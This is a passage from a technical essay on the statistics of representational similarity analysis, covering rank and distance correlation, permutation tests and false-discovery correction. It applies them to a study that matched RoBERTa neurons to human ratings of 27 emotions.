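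Direct rank correlation also handles curved relationships better. Suppose a neuron's activations for joy, surprise, sadness and anger are 0.90, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10. These are in the same order as the valence ratings, so the direct tau is 1. But the activations drop steeply after joy and then hardly change. Joy and surprise are 0.70 apart, while surprise and anger are only 0.10 apart, although the valence ratings put surprise and anger further apart. The tau between the matrices is therefore 0.73. Ranking the distances allows for a curved relationship between the two sets of distances, but a curved relationship between activations and ratings still lowers the score.

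Weak relationships are also harder to detect from distances. If activations and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, their squared distances have a correlation of r². A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.09. Likewise, the adding neuron from the previous example has a direct tau of 0.50 with valence, but the tau between the matrices is 0.

RSA detects one kind of relationship that direct correlation misses. A neuron might be most active for emotions at both ends of the valence scale, such as love and grief, and least active for neutral ones. If the emotions are spread evenly over the ratings 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the activation equals the distance from 5, the direct correlation is 0. With many emotions, the tau between the matrices is about 0.18. So a modest match with valence could come from a neuron that separates intense emotions from neutral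 ones, but not pleasant ones from unpleasant ones.

### Distance correlation

Statisticians have a measure designed to detect relationships of any shape, and it also starts from tables of distances. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) defines this measure, distance correlation, by analogy with ordinary correlation. To calculate it, one first centres both tables:

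Aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of the whole table)

where aᵢⱼ is the distance between emotions i and j. After this step, every row and column adds up to zero. Doing the same to the other table gives Bᵢⱼ. The squared distance correlation is

R² = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over the whole table, including the diagonal.

Centring removes the effect of an emotion that is far from all the others. In the four-emotion example, joy has the largest average distance in both tables. Kendall's tau counts the resulting large distances as agreement, whereas distance correlation first subtracts joy's average from its row and column.

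*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) explains that, in an unlimited sample, distance correlation is zero only if the two variables are completely independent. Neither kind of tau has this property. Distance correlation can therefore detect the neuron that is active at both ends of the valence scale, and its value is 0.53 in the evenly spread case. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) uses a similar U-shaped relationship to show how distance correlation differs from ordinary correlation.

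However, distance correlation also doesn't show the direction of a relationship, because it uses only the distances and is never negative. It is also biased upward in small samples. For the four emotions in the worked example, R² is 0.96, but its average over all possible shufflings of the emotion names is still 0.57. Tau between the matrices averages 0 over the same shufflings. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* describes a version that corrects this bias, and using it would be advisable with only 27 emotions.

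Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, point out that a significant correlation between two dissimilarity matrices, like a significant distance correlation, mainly shows that the two systems share some information. It is weak evidence for any particular account of what they share. Schütt and colleagues add that correlations between matrices can be negative when items close together in one system tend to be far apart in the other.

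### When comparing matrices is worth the extra step

A neuron and an attribute are each represented by one number per emotion, so they can be compared without first matching parts of one to parts of the other. Researchers do face that matching problem when they compare a whole layer of a model with a brain, and RSA was originally developed to deal with it.

In *Brain-model neural similarity reveals abstractive summarization performance* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 13 people read eight articles word by word while 28 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers compared these recordings with the hidden layers of three language models that summarise text. No electrode corresponds to any unit of the models, so correlating them directly would have required choosing pairs arbitrarily or fitting a large set of weights. RSA requires neither. The researchers found that deeper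 layers were more similar to the brain recordings.

The method can also test a single attribute against a pattern made of many measurements. *Past and present goals are represented concurrently during visual search* uses a matrix of distances between the places where people were looking for a target and compares it with voltage patterns measured during the search.

RSA is also useful for human similarity judgements. Li and colleagues asked 61 people to judge how similar pairs of emotions were, so there are no individual scores for the 27 emotions to correlate with other data. Researchers can use the judgements to place the emotions in a space, but rotating that space doesn't change any distances, so its axes have no fixed meaning. Comparing matrices avoids having to choose axes. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* reports such a comparison for objects. People's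 judgements of how similar the objects were matched the pattern of magnetic brain signals as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after the objects appeared.

Li and colleagues used Kendall's tau between matrices to measure how well each attribute fits people's judgements, and they used the same measure to select neurons for each attribute. This consistency is one good reason to use RSA for single neurons too. A direct correlation would have been more informative about each neuron, but the two analyses would then have used different measures.

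Another alternative is an encoding model, which predicts each neuron's activation from several attributes at once and could identify the adding neuron as a mixture of valence and arousal. But it has to estimate a weight for each attribute, and with 14 attributes and only 27 emotions, it could fit almost any neuron fairly well by chance. Researchers would need to keep the weights small and test the predictions on emotions left out of the fitting. RSA has no weights to estimate. However, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), who compare the two approaches in *Representational models*, note that RSA on a whole population disregards which neuron does what and whether a few neurons or many carry the information. Li and colleagues kept this information by analysing each neuron separately.

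### Choosing a distance for a whole layer

For one neuron, the absolute difference is the only sensible choice among the usual distances. In a whole layer, each emotion is a list of thousands of activations, and there are several ways to measure how far apart two lists are. Three are common:

- Euclidean distance is √Σ(uₖ − vₖ)², where uₖ and vₖ are the activations of neuron k for the two emotions.
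- Cosine distance is 1 − Σuₖvₖ / √(Σuₖ² · Σvₖ²). It depends on the angle between the two lists and ignores their lengths.
- Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the ordinary correlation between the two lists across neurons. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each list's own average.

The choice of distance can change which emotions are close. Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations are (1, 2, 1) for annoyance, (3, 6, 3) for anger and (2, 1, 1) for joy.

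| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance and anger | 4.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Annoyance and joy | 1.41 | 0.17 | 1.50 |

By Euclidean distance, annoyance is closer to joy than to anger. By the other two measures, annoyance and anger are identical, because anger has the same pattern at three times the strength. The right choice depends on whether a difference in strength should count as a difference between emotions. The disagreement disappears if researchers first rescale every pattern to have an average of zero and a length of one. The squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2r, as *Variational representational similarity analysis* notes, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as correlation distance.

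Euclidean and cosine distance also respond differently to activity that all emotions share. If we add 10 to every activation in the example, the Euclidean distances stay the same, but the cosine distance between annoyance and joy falls from 0.17 to 0.003. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte prefer Euclidean distance partly because it does not depend on the baseline. The activity that trained prompts share from the yes/no task cancels in Euclidean distances but could make all the cosine distances small. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each neuron's average over the 27 emotions before computing cosine distance.

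Neurons with a large range dominate the sum in Euclidean distance. For brain recordings, Schütt and colleagues recommend dividing each channel by its noise level, which always did at least as well as leaving the channels unscaled. The Mahalanobis distance also corrects for noise that several channels share.

### Distances and noise

Noise makes distances too large on average, even for a single neuron. If two emotions have the same true activation, their measured activations will still differ slightly, and the distance between them can only be positive. For activations averaged over 12 training runs, the expected squared distance is

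(true difference)² + σᵢ²/12 + σⱼ²/12

where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of the neuron's activation across runs for the two emotions. Schütt and colleagues warn that when some conditions are noisier than others, this bias adds a structure to the matrix that has nothing to do with what the system represents. The accuracy of the grief, fear and remorse prompts varied much more between runs than that of most others. If their activations varied more as well, grief, fear and remorse will tend to appear further from other emotions than they really are.

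Cross-validated distances remove this bias. Instead of squaring one difference, researchers multiply differences from two separate runs:

(difference in run 1) × (difference in run 2)

The distance for a whole layer is the sum of these products over all neurons. Suppose a neuron's true activations for grief and remorse are equal, but noise produces a difference of 0.3 in one run and −0.1 in another. The average difference is 0.1, so the ordinary squared distance is 0.01. The cross-validated distance is the product of the two differences, 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. Other pairs of runs will give positive products, and over many pairs the average approaches the true value of zero. A real difference has the same sign in most runs, so its products are mostly positive.

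Li and colleagues averaged the activations over all 12 runs before calculating distances, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. Because the runs for each emotion were separate, a researcher could use the same data to build a cross-validated matrix for every neuron, averaged over the 66 possible pairs of runs. This would improve accuracy for unstable emotions such as grief, but it would lose some precision for stable ones such as gratitude, because cross-validated distances vary more than ordinary ones, especially with few runs.

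## How is a real match told from chance across half a million tests?

Some of Li and colleagues' 516,096 values of Kendall's tau would be high even if no neuron encoded anything about emotion. Researchers use p-values to separate real matches from chance ones. Here, a p-value is the probability that a neuron unrelated to an attribute would match it at least as well as the neuron in question. The p-value for each neuron and attribute must first be calculated correctly, which is harder than it seems when the data are distances. Even correct p-values must then be adjusted for the number of tests, because a one-in-a-thousand coincidence will happen about 500 times in half a million tests.

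### Why 351 distances are not 351 observations

The standard formulas for a correlation's significance assume independent observations, but all 351 distances in a neuron's matrix come from the same 27 activations. If a few bad training runs raise a neuron's average activation for grief, the 26 distances between grief and the other emotions all change together. Every distance shares an emotion with 50 of the other 350, so the matrix contains much less information than 351 independent measurements would.

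*Through the Looking Glass* (Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of eye tracking as a benchmark for language models, therefore advises against applying ordinary tests to the cells of such matrices. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), ignoring the dependence also makes it harder to tell which of several models fits best. The paper proposes "whitening" the errors in the distances, which means rescaling them so that they are equally large and uncorrelated.

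We can calculate the size of the problem for an idealised case, in which the activations and the ratings are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution. (This calculation does not come from Li and colleagues.) If the 351 distances were independent, the ordinary correlation between the two matrices would vary around zero with a standard deviation of

1 / √351 = 0.053

In fact, two distances that share an emotion, such as grief–joy and grief–anger, are correlated, because an emotion with an extreme activation is far from most others. For normally distributed values, this correlation is

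c = (√3/2 + π/12 − 1) / (π/2 − 1) = 0.224

If the two matrices agree by accident on one pair of emotions, they therefore tend to agree on the 50 pairs that overlap with it as well. The standard deviation becomes approximately

√[(1 + 50c²) / 351] = 0.100

where c is squared because both matrices have the overlap. This formula is slightly too high for small samples, and with 27 emotions the standard deviation is about 0.094.

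Suppose a neuron's matrix correlates at 0.21 with the valence matrix. If the distances were independent, this result would be 4 standard deviations above zero, and chance would produce one this high about once in 30,000 tests. Because they aren't independent, the result is only about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and chance produces one this high about once in 90 tests. If none of the neurons had anything to do with emotion, nearly 6,000 of the 516,096 correlations would still be this high, compared with the roughly 16 predicted by assuming independence.

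Kendall's tau has the same weakness because it uses the same distances. If the distances were independent, its standard deviation would be 0.036, but the true value is probably larger by a similar factor.

### Shuffling the emotion names

A label permutation test avoids the problem by generating chance results from the data themselves. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) sets out the procedure, which Mantel introduced in 1967 for any two tables of distances between the same items. Mantel multiplied the matching distances and added up the products, but the steps are the same with tau:

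1. Calculate tau between the neuron's matrix and the attribute's matrix.
2. Shuffle the emotion names on one of the two lists, so that the rating for grief might now belong to pride.
3. Build that list's matrix again and recalculate tau.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of all results, including the original one, that are at least as high as the original tau.

The shuffling has to move the 27 emotion names rather than the 351 pairwise distances. When the rating for grief moves to pride, all its distances move with it, so distances that shared an emotion in the original matrix still share one in every shuffled matrix.

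In the earlier example with joy, surprise, sadness and anger, tau between the matrices was 0.60. Four names have 24 possible orders, and three of these produce a tau of at least 0.60: the original order, the one that swaps sadness and anger, and the one in which the activations rise steadily from joy to anger. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125. If we shuffle the six distances separately instead, 49 of the 720 possible orders reach 0.60, and the p-value falls to 0.068, which makes the match look almost twice as unlikely as it is.

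The 27 emotion names can be ordered in about 10²⁸ ways, so researchers try a random sample of those orders. Nili and colleagues point out that six items would be too few, because they can be ordered in only 720 ways. Their software sets a minimum of 20 items, which the list of 27 emotions meets.

The test assumes that the items are exchangeable, as *Adaptive Mantel Test for Association Testing in Imaging Genetics Data* (2017) notes, so that every assignment of names would be equally likely if the neuron and the attribute were unrelated. This assumption is doubtful for the GoEmotions list because it contains near-synonyms such as anger and annoyance, which share some of their training comments and probably receive similar ratings on most attributes. A neuron that responds to swearing would have similar activations for both, so its matrix would share a few small distances with almost any attribute's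 matrix. Shuffling separates the near-synonyms, so the shuffled matrices agree with the attribute's matrix less than an irrelevant neuron's matrix would. Schütt and colleagues describe the same tendency in brain research, where even very different representations usually have positively correlated matrices because very similar stimuli are similar in all of them.

Velichkovsky and colleagues mention the option of restricting the shuffling, which would make the test stricter. For example, researchers could shuffle the names separately within the 12 positive, 11 negative and four ambiguous emotions. Every shuffled list would then preserve the contrast between positive and negative emotions. A neuron that only separates these two groups would no longer stand out from the shuffled results, but one that also orders the emotions within each group still would.

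A partial Mantel test, which controls for a third matrix, could show whether a neuron still matches valence after accounting for how much the accuracy of each emotion's prompts varied between runs. But it uses the same shuffling, so near-synonyms are still a problem.

Turning activations into distances loses information, so a test can miss real matches even when its p-values are valid. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) cites studies in which other tests, including one based on distance covariance, detected real relationships more often than the Mantel test. In the idealised case of normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.3 between activations and ratings is about 1.5 standard deviations above chance when measured directly, but less than one when measured through the distances.

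### Repeated runs and resampled emotions

Nili and colleagues recommend another test, the signed-rank test, for most brain studies. It requires several measurements of the same correlation, usually one per person. Researchers rank these values by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the positive ones. If there is no relationship, each value is as likely to be negative as positive, so they can calculate how often chance would produce a sum at least that high.

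Suppose five training runs give taus of 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and −0.03 for one neuron and valence. The negative value is the smallest in magnitude, so it has rank 1, and the ranks of the positive values add up to 14 out of 15. Only two of the 32 possible patterns of signs give a sum of 14 or 15, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

Nili and colleagues use the signed-rank test by default for 12 or more people. They say it would also work for a single person with at least 12 independent matrices. The 12 random seeds in Li and colleagues' study just meet this requirement. The code published by thunlp uses the same seeds for all 27 emotions (the odd numbers from 1 to 19, 42 and 100), so it would be easy to build one complete matrix per seed for every neuron.

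Such a test would show whether a neuron's tau is likely to stay positive if someone trains new prompts for the same 27 emotions. It would not rule out a coincidence that recurs in every run. For example, a neuron may respond to the formality of the training comments, and the comments about pleasant emotions may happen to be slightly more formal. Because every run uses largely the same comments, tau could then be positive all 12 times, even though the neuron would not match valence for a different set of emotions.

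Schütt and colleagues used simulations to show how serious this can be. They created pairs of models that predicted brain activity equally well over 1,000 conditions, such as 1,000 pictures, then drew a smaller set of conditions for each simulated experiment. By luck, one model would fit this set a little better than the other. In tests that accounted only for the variation between people, this chance difference was more likely to appear statistically significant as the number of people grew. With 40 people, these tests gave a false positive in up to 60% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%.

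A bootstrap over emotions simulates choosing a new list. It draws 27 emotions at random from the original 27, allowing repeats, so a typical draw contains about 17 different emotions. Researchers then recalculate tau, leaving out the distances between copies of the same emotion. After many draws, the spread of the results shows how much tau depends on which emotions are on the list.

| Test | What varies | What a significant result applies to |
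|---|---|---|
| Label permutation | The assignment of names | The same emotions and the same measurements |
| Signed-rank test over people | The people | Other people, with the same emotions |
| Signed-rank test over seeds | The trained prompts | New training runs, with the same emotions |
| Bootstrap over emotions | The list of emotions | Other emotions of the same kind |

Whether a test must generalise to new items depends on the claim. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a finger-movement study that tested all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to. The GoEmotions list is only a selection of emotions, so a claim that a neuron matches valence in general needs a test that generalises to new emotions.

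The bootstrap has its own inaccuracies. Nili and colleagues warned that the basic version is slightly optimistic. Schütt and colleagues later found that it does underestimate the uncertainty when there are few people, but overestimates it when there are fewer than about 40 conditions. With 27 emotions, it would probably miss some real matches. Resampling people and conditions together is more cautious still, because the measurement noise then enters the estimated variance three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstraps:

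corrected variance = 2 × (V₁ + V₂) − V₁₂

where V₁ is the variance of the results when only the people are resampled, V₂ the variance when only the conditions are, and V₁₂ the variance when both are. The noise enters V₁ and V₂ once each and V₁₂ three times, so it remains only once in the total.

Li and colleagues used a bootstrap for the human similarity judgements, but left it out for the neurons because it would have taken too many calculations.

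### Correcting for 516,096 tests

Studies that use RSA on brains often involve few comparisons. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) played sounds from eight categories to blind and sighted people and showed pictures from the same categories to other sighted people. They compared the matrices of each pair of groups in two brain regions. This makes only six correlations, so correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power only slightly. In one region, the matrices of blind listeners and sighted viewers correlated at 0.34, which was significant in a permutation test after correction (p = .0002).

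With 516,096 tests and no correction, a threshold of p < .01 would produce about 5,160 chance matches. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also rejects many real matches. Researchers who expect thousands of real matches can usually tolerate a few false ones, so they control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results they declare significant. At an FDR of .01, a list of 10,000 matches should contain no more than about 100 false ones on average.

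The usual procedure is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the chosen rate. They then declare the first k results significant.

Suppose there are five tests, q is .05, and the sorted p-values are .004, .022, .026, .045 and .30. The thresholds are .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05. The third is the largest p-value below its threshold, so the first three results count as significant. This includes the second, although .022 is above its threshold of .02.

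This rule keeps its promise if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The tests on RoBERTa are related. Neurons in the same layer receive the same incoming vector, and attributes such as valence and likeness to a happy face overlap. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli rule allows for any kind of dependence between tests by dividing every threshold by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

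In the example with five tests, this sum is 2.28 and only the first result remains significant. For 516,096 tests, the sum is 13.7. The table shows the thresholds at q = .01.

| Rank of the result | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The threshold a p-value must fall below to count as a real match is extremely small if only one neuron matches one attribute, and much higher if many neurons match.

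Both rules assume the p-values are correct. The factor of 13.7 allows for dependence between tests, such as between two neurons, but not for dependence among the 351 distances that produce each p-value. If no neuron is related to any attribute, either rule at q = .01 should declare nothing significant in at least 99% of studies. But if researchers calculate the p-values as if the distances were independent, then with the standard deviations from the idealised normal case, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule would declare roughly 12,000 matches and the stricter rule roughly 3,000, all of them false.

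### Which test Li and colleagues ran

In their preprint, Li and colleagues compared the matrices with a "one-tailed sign-rank test", which counts only positive relationships as matches. They controlled the false discovery rate at q < .01 across all neurons and attributes, and found significant matches for all 14 attributes. For the correction, they cite Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 paper, which discusses both the Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli procedures, so the citation alone doesn't show which one they used.

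It is also unclear which values the signed-rank test was run on. The test needs several values of the same correlation, but Li and colleagues averaged the activations over the 12 seeds before building the matrices. This left one matrix per neuron and one per attribute, so each neuron-attribute pair had only one tau.

The human raters can't have supplied the repeated values for every attribute. Each of the 30 people who rated valence could have had a separate matrix, but the people who answered the appraisal questions could not, because each had recalled an event for only one emotion.

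The test may have been run across the seeds, with 12 taus for each neuron and attribute, although the description mentions only averaged activations. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, when all 12 taus are positive. This is far above the thresholds that apply to the smallest p-values in the ranking. Under the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, about 173,000 tests, a third of the total, would have to reach this minimum for any result to be significant. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, 12,600 would be enough.

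Unrelated neurons might reach even the higher number. A neuron unrelated to valence still has some tau with it, and that tau is positive for somewhat less than half of such neurons. If a neuron's activations hardly changed between runs, a positive tau would stay positive in all 12. With very stable activations, more than 200,000 of the 516,096 tests could reach the minimum p-value by chance. The activations for grief, fear and remorse were probably not that stable, since the accuracy of their prompts varied widely. Still, a significant result would show only that retraining the prompts gives a similar tau.

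The test may instead have treated the 351 pairs of emotions as its observations. Li and colleagues say that they used "only the lower triangle" of each matrix, which fits this interpretation. However, a signed-rank test on the pairs would check whether differences in rating points are larger than differences in activation, which is meaningless because the units differ. A standard significance test for Kendall's tau would make more sense, and "sign-rank" may be a loose name for it. That test wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent, so its p-values would be too small, as in the example with 3,000 or 12,000 false matches.

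A reader could settle the question by checking what the study's code passes to the test. thunlp names the script that ranks the neurons as *analysis_RSA_by_neuron.R*. Until someone checks it, the reported significance is weak evidence that any particular neuron matches an attribute better than chance. The question doesn't affect the taus or the neuron ranking based on them. Li and colleagues used this ranking, not the p-values, to choose which neurons to switch off.

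### Shuffling once for all neurons

Label permutation would give usable p-values, and a 2026 study of newer models used it, but it can require a very large number of shuffles. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the first-rank Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 700 million shuffles for each neuron–attribute pair. If 10,000 tests passed, about 70,000 shuffles would be enough, but nobody knows in advance how many tests will pass.

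Researchers can avoid this by testing all the neurons together. They shuffle the 27 names once, apply the same new order to all 14 attributes, recalculate all 516,096 taus, and record only the largest. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how high the best match in the whole model gets by chance. The threshold is the 250th largest of the recorded values, which only 5% of them exceed. Any neuron whose original tau is above the threshold counts as a match, and the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests is about 5%.

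This method handles both kinds of dependence because each shuffle preserves the overlaps between distances within a matrix and the relationships among neurons and among attributes. If 1,000 neurons have nearly identical activations, their match scores rise and fall together in every shuffle, so they count as little more than one neuron. The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule doesn't use these relationships, so it must allow for the worst possible dependence.

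Recalculating every tau takes about 32 billion comparisons per shuffle, so Schütt and colleagues offer a faster rank correlation. With this kind of correlation, researchers can rank each neuron's distances once and then use matrix multiplication for each shuffle. This takes about 180 million multiplications per shuffle, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second.

The attributes may need separate thresholds. If one emotion has a far more extreme rating than the others on some attribute, chance correlations with that attribute vary more, and most of the largest values will come from it. A shared threshold is then unnecessarily high for the other 13 attributes. To set separate thresholds, researchers can record the largest tau for each attribute and divide the 5% by 14.

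Only strong matches pass this threshold. If chance correlations were normally distributed and the neurons varied independently, the threshold would be about 5.2 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.49 between the matrices. To reach it, a neuron's activations would need a direct correlation of about 0.73 with the ratings. Similarities among the neurons would lower the threshold. But chance correlations between matrices are more often extremely high than extremely low, which would raise it, so the shuffles are the only way to find its actual value.

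Researchers can also use the same shuffles to test whether RoBERTa has any valence neurons, without identifying which ones they are. They choose a threshold in advance, such as a tau of 0.2, and count the neurons that exceed it for valence in the original data and in each shuffle. If 4,000 neurons exceed it in the original data, and fewer than 4,000 do in all but 1% of the shuffles, the p-value is about 0.01. The average count across shuffles also gives a rough estimate of the false discovery rate. If that average is 400, about a tenth of the 4,000 neurons probably exceed the threshold by chance. This method requires only 14 p-values, one per attribute, and would directly test Li and colleagues' claim that a subset of neurons matches each attribute.

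## Which neurons matched, and how specific is a match to one attribute?

Li and colleagues found significant matches for all 14 attributes among neurons from all 12 layers of RoBERTa. They concluded that the attributes have distinct populations of neurons. The matches alone can't establish this, because a neuron that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones will also match any other attribute that separates them.

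### Matches for every attribute

Li and colleagues show the number of matching neurons in each layer, and their taus, as shades of colour in figures without printed values. They also published the activations and the ratings, so a reader can recalculate both.

*Human Emotion Knowledge Representation Emerges in Large Language Model* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports some values for RoBERTa as a whole. It treats all 36,864 activations for an emotion as one pattern and measures the cosine distances between patterns. The resulting matrix matched 10 of the 14 attributes significantly. Tau ranged from 0.07 for control to 0.26 for relevance to others, and was 0.22 for valence. Arousal was one of the four attributes that did not match.

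The scan of single neurons therefore found matches even for attributes that the overall pattern did not match. A small group of neurons may encode arousal while the rest of the pattern hides it, which is the problem Chrupała and Alishahi described for sentence length. But the scan had 36,864 chances to find a match for each attribute, so some or all of the arousal neurons could be coincidental matches.

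The high value for relevance to others is odd, because people showed no reliable sign of using this attribute when they judged how similar the emotions were. One possible reason is how people write on Reddit. Comments that express gratitude or admiration often address someone as "you", while comments that express nervousness more often use "I". Prompts trained on such comments could separate the emotions by pronoun, which would look like knowledge of whom an emotion concerns.

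Li and colleagues suggest that neurons in all layers match because both early and late stages of processing contribute to recognising emotions. But chance would produce the same spread, since each layer contains a twelfth of the neurons and 4,000 picked at random would include about 333 from every layer. The neurons that best matched relevance to others in the earlier version are a more informative exception, because they were concentrated in certain layers.

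Studies of newer models disagree about where emotion is represented. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* reports that emotion representations are in specific regions of a model. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) objects that the interventions in that study had unstable effects from layer to layer, which would fit a process that runs across many layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, also favour a process across many layers, because the effect of switching off neurons depended on both the layers and the share of neurons they chose.

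### Passing a threshold and making a list

Li and colleagues tested whether the tau between each neuron and each attribute was significantly above zero, which they call absolute correspondence. They also ranked all the neurons by tau for each attribute, which they call relative correspondence. For the ablation experiment, they took the top neurons from each ranking in sets of seven sizes, from 1,500 to 6,000 neurons (4% to 16% of the total).

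Ranking neurons by how well they match an attribute always produces a top 4,000, even if the model doesn't encode that attribute. For example, ranking them by how well they match the number of letters in each emotion's name would produce a list as long as the one for valence, but that list should mean nothing because RoBERTa never received the names.

Some neurons would appear to match an attribute even if none were related to it. If activations and ratings were unrelated and normally distributed, the matrices of the 4,000 best neurons would still correlate with the attribute's matrix at about 0.16 on average, because they are the 11% that correlate best by chance. The lists for valence and familiarity may also differ greatly in how well their neurons match. The 4,000th neuron for valence could have a higher tau than the 400th for familiarity, and both would still count as "attribute-specific".

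### Do the attributes have separate neurons?

Several sources claim that the attributes match separate populations of neurons. thunlp presents the lists of 4,000 neurons under the heading "Neurons Correspond Selectively to Emotional Attributes", and Tsinghua University's *Zhang Dan Research Group Publishes Study on Emotion Inference Mechanisms* (2024) describes different neuron populations for the 14 attributes. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues called the lists "less overlapping" and suggested that the human brain might also represent the attributes independently. They did not report how many neurons any two lists share.

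Some overlap is unavoidable. Fourteen lists of 4,000 have 56,000 places, and RoBERTa has only 36,864 neurons to fill them. Even if every neuron were on at least one list, 19,136 places would have to go to neurons that are already on another. With 91 pairs of lists, that is an average of at least 210 shared neurons per pair. Two random lists would share

4,000 × 4,000 / 36,864 = 434

neurons on average. The table shows what chance would produce for several list sizes.

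| Neurons per list | Places on 14 lists | Shared by two random lists | Neurons per random list that are on no other list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 21,000 | 61 | 874 |
| 2,500 | 35,000 | 170 | 1,003 |
| 4,000 | 56,000 | 434 | 899 |
| 6,000 | 84,000 | 977 | 596 |

If the lists were random sets of 4,000 neurons, fewer than a quarter of the neurons on each list would appear on no other list. So unless the real lists overlap much less than random ones, "distinct populations" can't mean that most of the neurons that match fairness match only fairness.

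Similar attributes should match almost the same neurons. For example, valence and likeness to a happy face should do so if people's ratings of the two put the emotions in almost the same order. If their lists shared only 434 neurons, most of the neurons on each list would be there because of noise.

Supporting the claim would require all 91 overlaps and two benchmarks. The lower benchmark is the overlap that remains after shuffling the emotion names separately for each attribute. This is better than assuming random lists, because neurons with similar activations tend to enter a list together. The upper benchmark is the overlap between two lists for the same attribute, each made from a different six of the 12 training runs. If the two valence lists shared 3,000 neurons while valence and fairness shared 700, the valence and fairness populations would be largely distinct. If the two valence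 lists shared only 900, the lists would be too unstable to support any claim about populations.

It would also help to know how much better each neuron matches one attribute than the others. A neuron with a tau of 0.30 for fairness and 0.29 for valence can fall just below the cutoff for the valence list, which makes it look more specific to fairness than it is.

### Attributes that rise and fall together

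Valence, likeness to a happy face and fairness probably rank many of the 27 emotions similarly. Gratitude is pleasant, fits a smiling face and usually follows good treatment. Anger is the opposite on all three. A neuron that encodes only valence will therefore match all three matrices, even though it encodes no separate information about faces or fairness.

Partial correlation estimates how much of a match remains after accounting for another attribute. If r(N,H) is the correlation between a neuron's matrix and the happy-face matrix, r(N,V) the correlation between the neuron's matrix and the valence matrix, and r(V,H) the correlation between the two attributes' matrices, then the partial correlation with the happy face is

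[r(N,H) − r(N,V) · r(V,H)] / √{[1 − r(N,V)²] · [1 − r(V,H)²]}

The subtracted product is the match with the happy face expected from valence alone. The following example uses three imaginary neurons and assumes a correlation of 0.80 between the matrices for valence and the happy face.

| Neuron | Correlation with valence | Correlation with happy face | Valence, controlling for happy face | Happy face, controlling for valence |
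|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

All three neurons could easily be on both lists of 4,000. But neuron A matches the happy face only because it matches valence (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32), and neuron C matches valence only because it matches the happy face. Part of neuron B's match to each attribute is not explained by the other attribute. The same formula exists for Kendall's tau, but a partial tau of zero is only a rough sign that no relationship remains after accounting for the other attribute.

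Researchers already use this kind of control on brain data. In *More than labels*, people judged the valence of emotion words. RSA revealed information about the words in many parts of the brain, even after the researchers controlled for valence and word length.

With 14 attributes, a regression can control for all of them at once. It predicts the neuron's distances from the distances on every attribute:

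dₖ(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ · d_valence(i, j) + β₂ · d_arousal(i, j) + … + β₁₄ · d_familiarity(i, j) + error

Replacing each distance with its rank keeps the analysis close to Kendall's tau. The coefficient β₁ then measures how the neuron's distances change with valence when the other 13 attributes are held constant. A label permutation test can show whether β₁ is larger than expected by chance.

The regression can separate two attributes only through emotions on which they differ. Relief, for example, helps separate valence from the happy face if it is very pleasant but does not look much like a happy face. With only 27 emotions, there may be few such cases. If the other 13 matrices together explain 90% of the variation in the valence matrix, the variance of β₁ is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times what it would be with unrelated attributes. Many real valence neurons would then fail the test. A more practical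 approach would be to merge near-duplicates first, such as valence and the happy face, and then compare four or five attributes that differ clearly.

Noise in the ratings causes a different error. Controlling for an imperfect measure of valence removes only part of valence's influence, and the rest can look like a match with the happy face. The appraisals are especially prone to this error because they had the fewest raters per emotion. A neuron that encodes fairness could seem to match valence even after controlling for fairness, because the fairness ratings are too noisy to remove fairness's whole effect.

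### Controls for the matches

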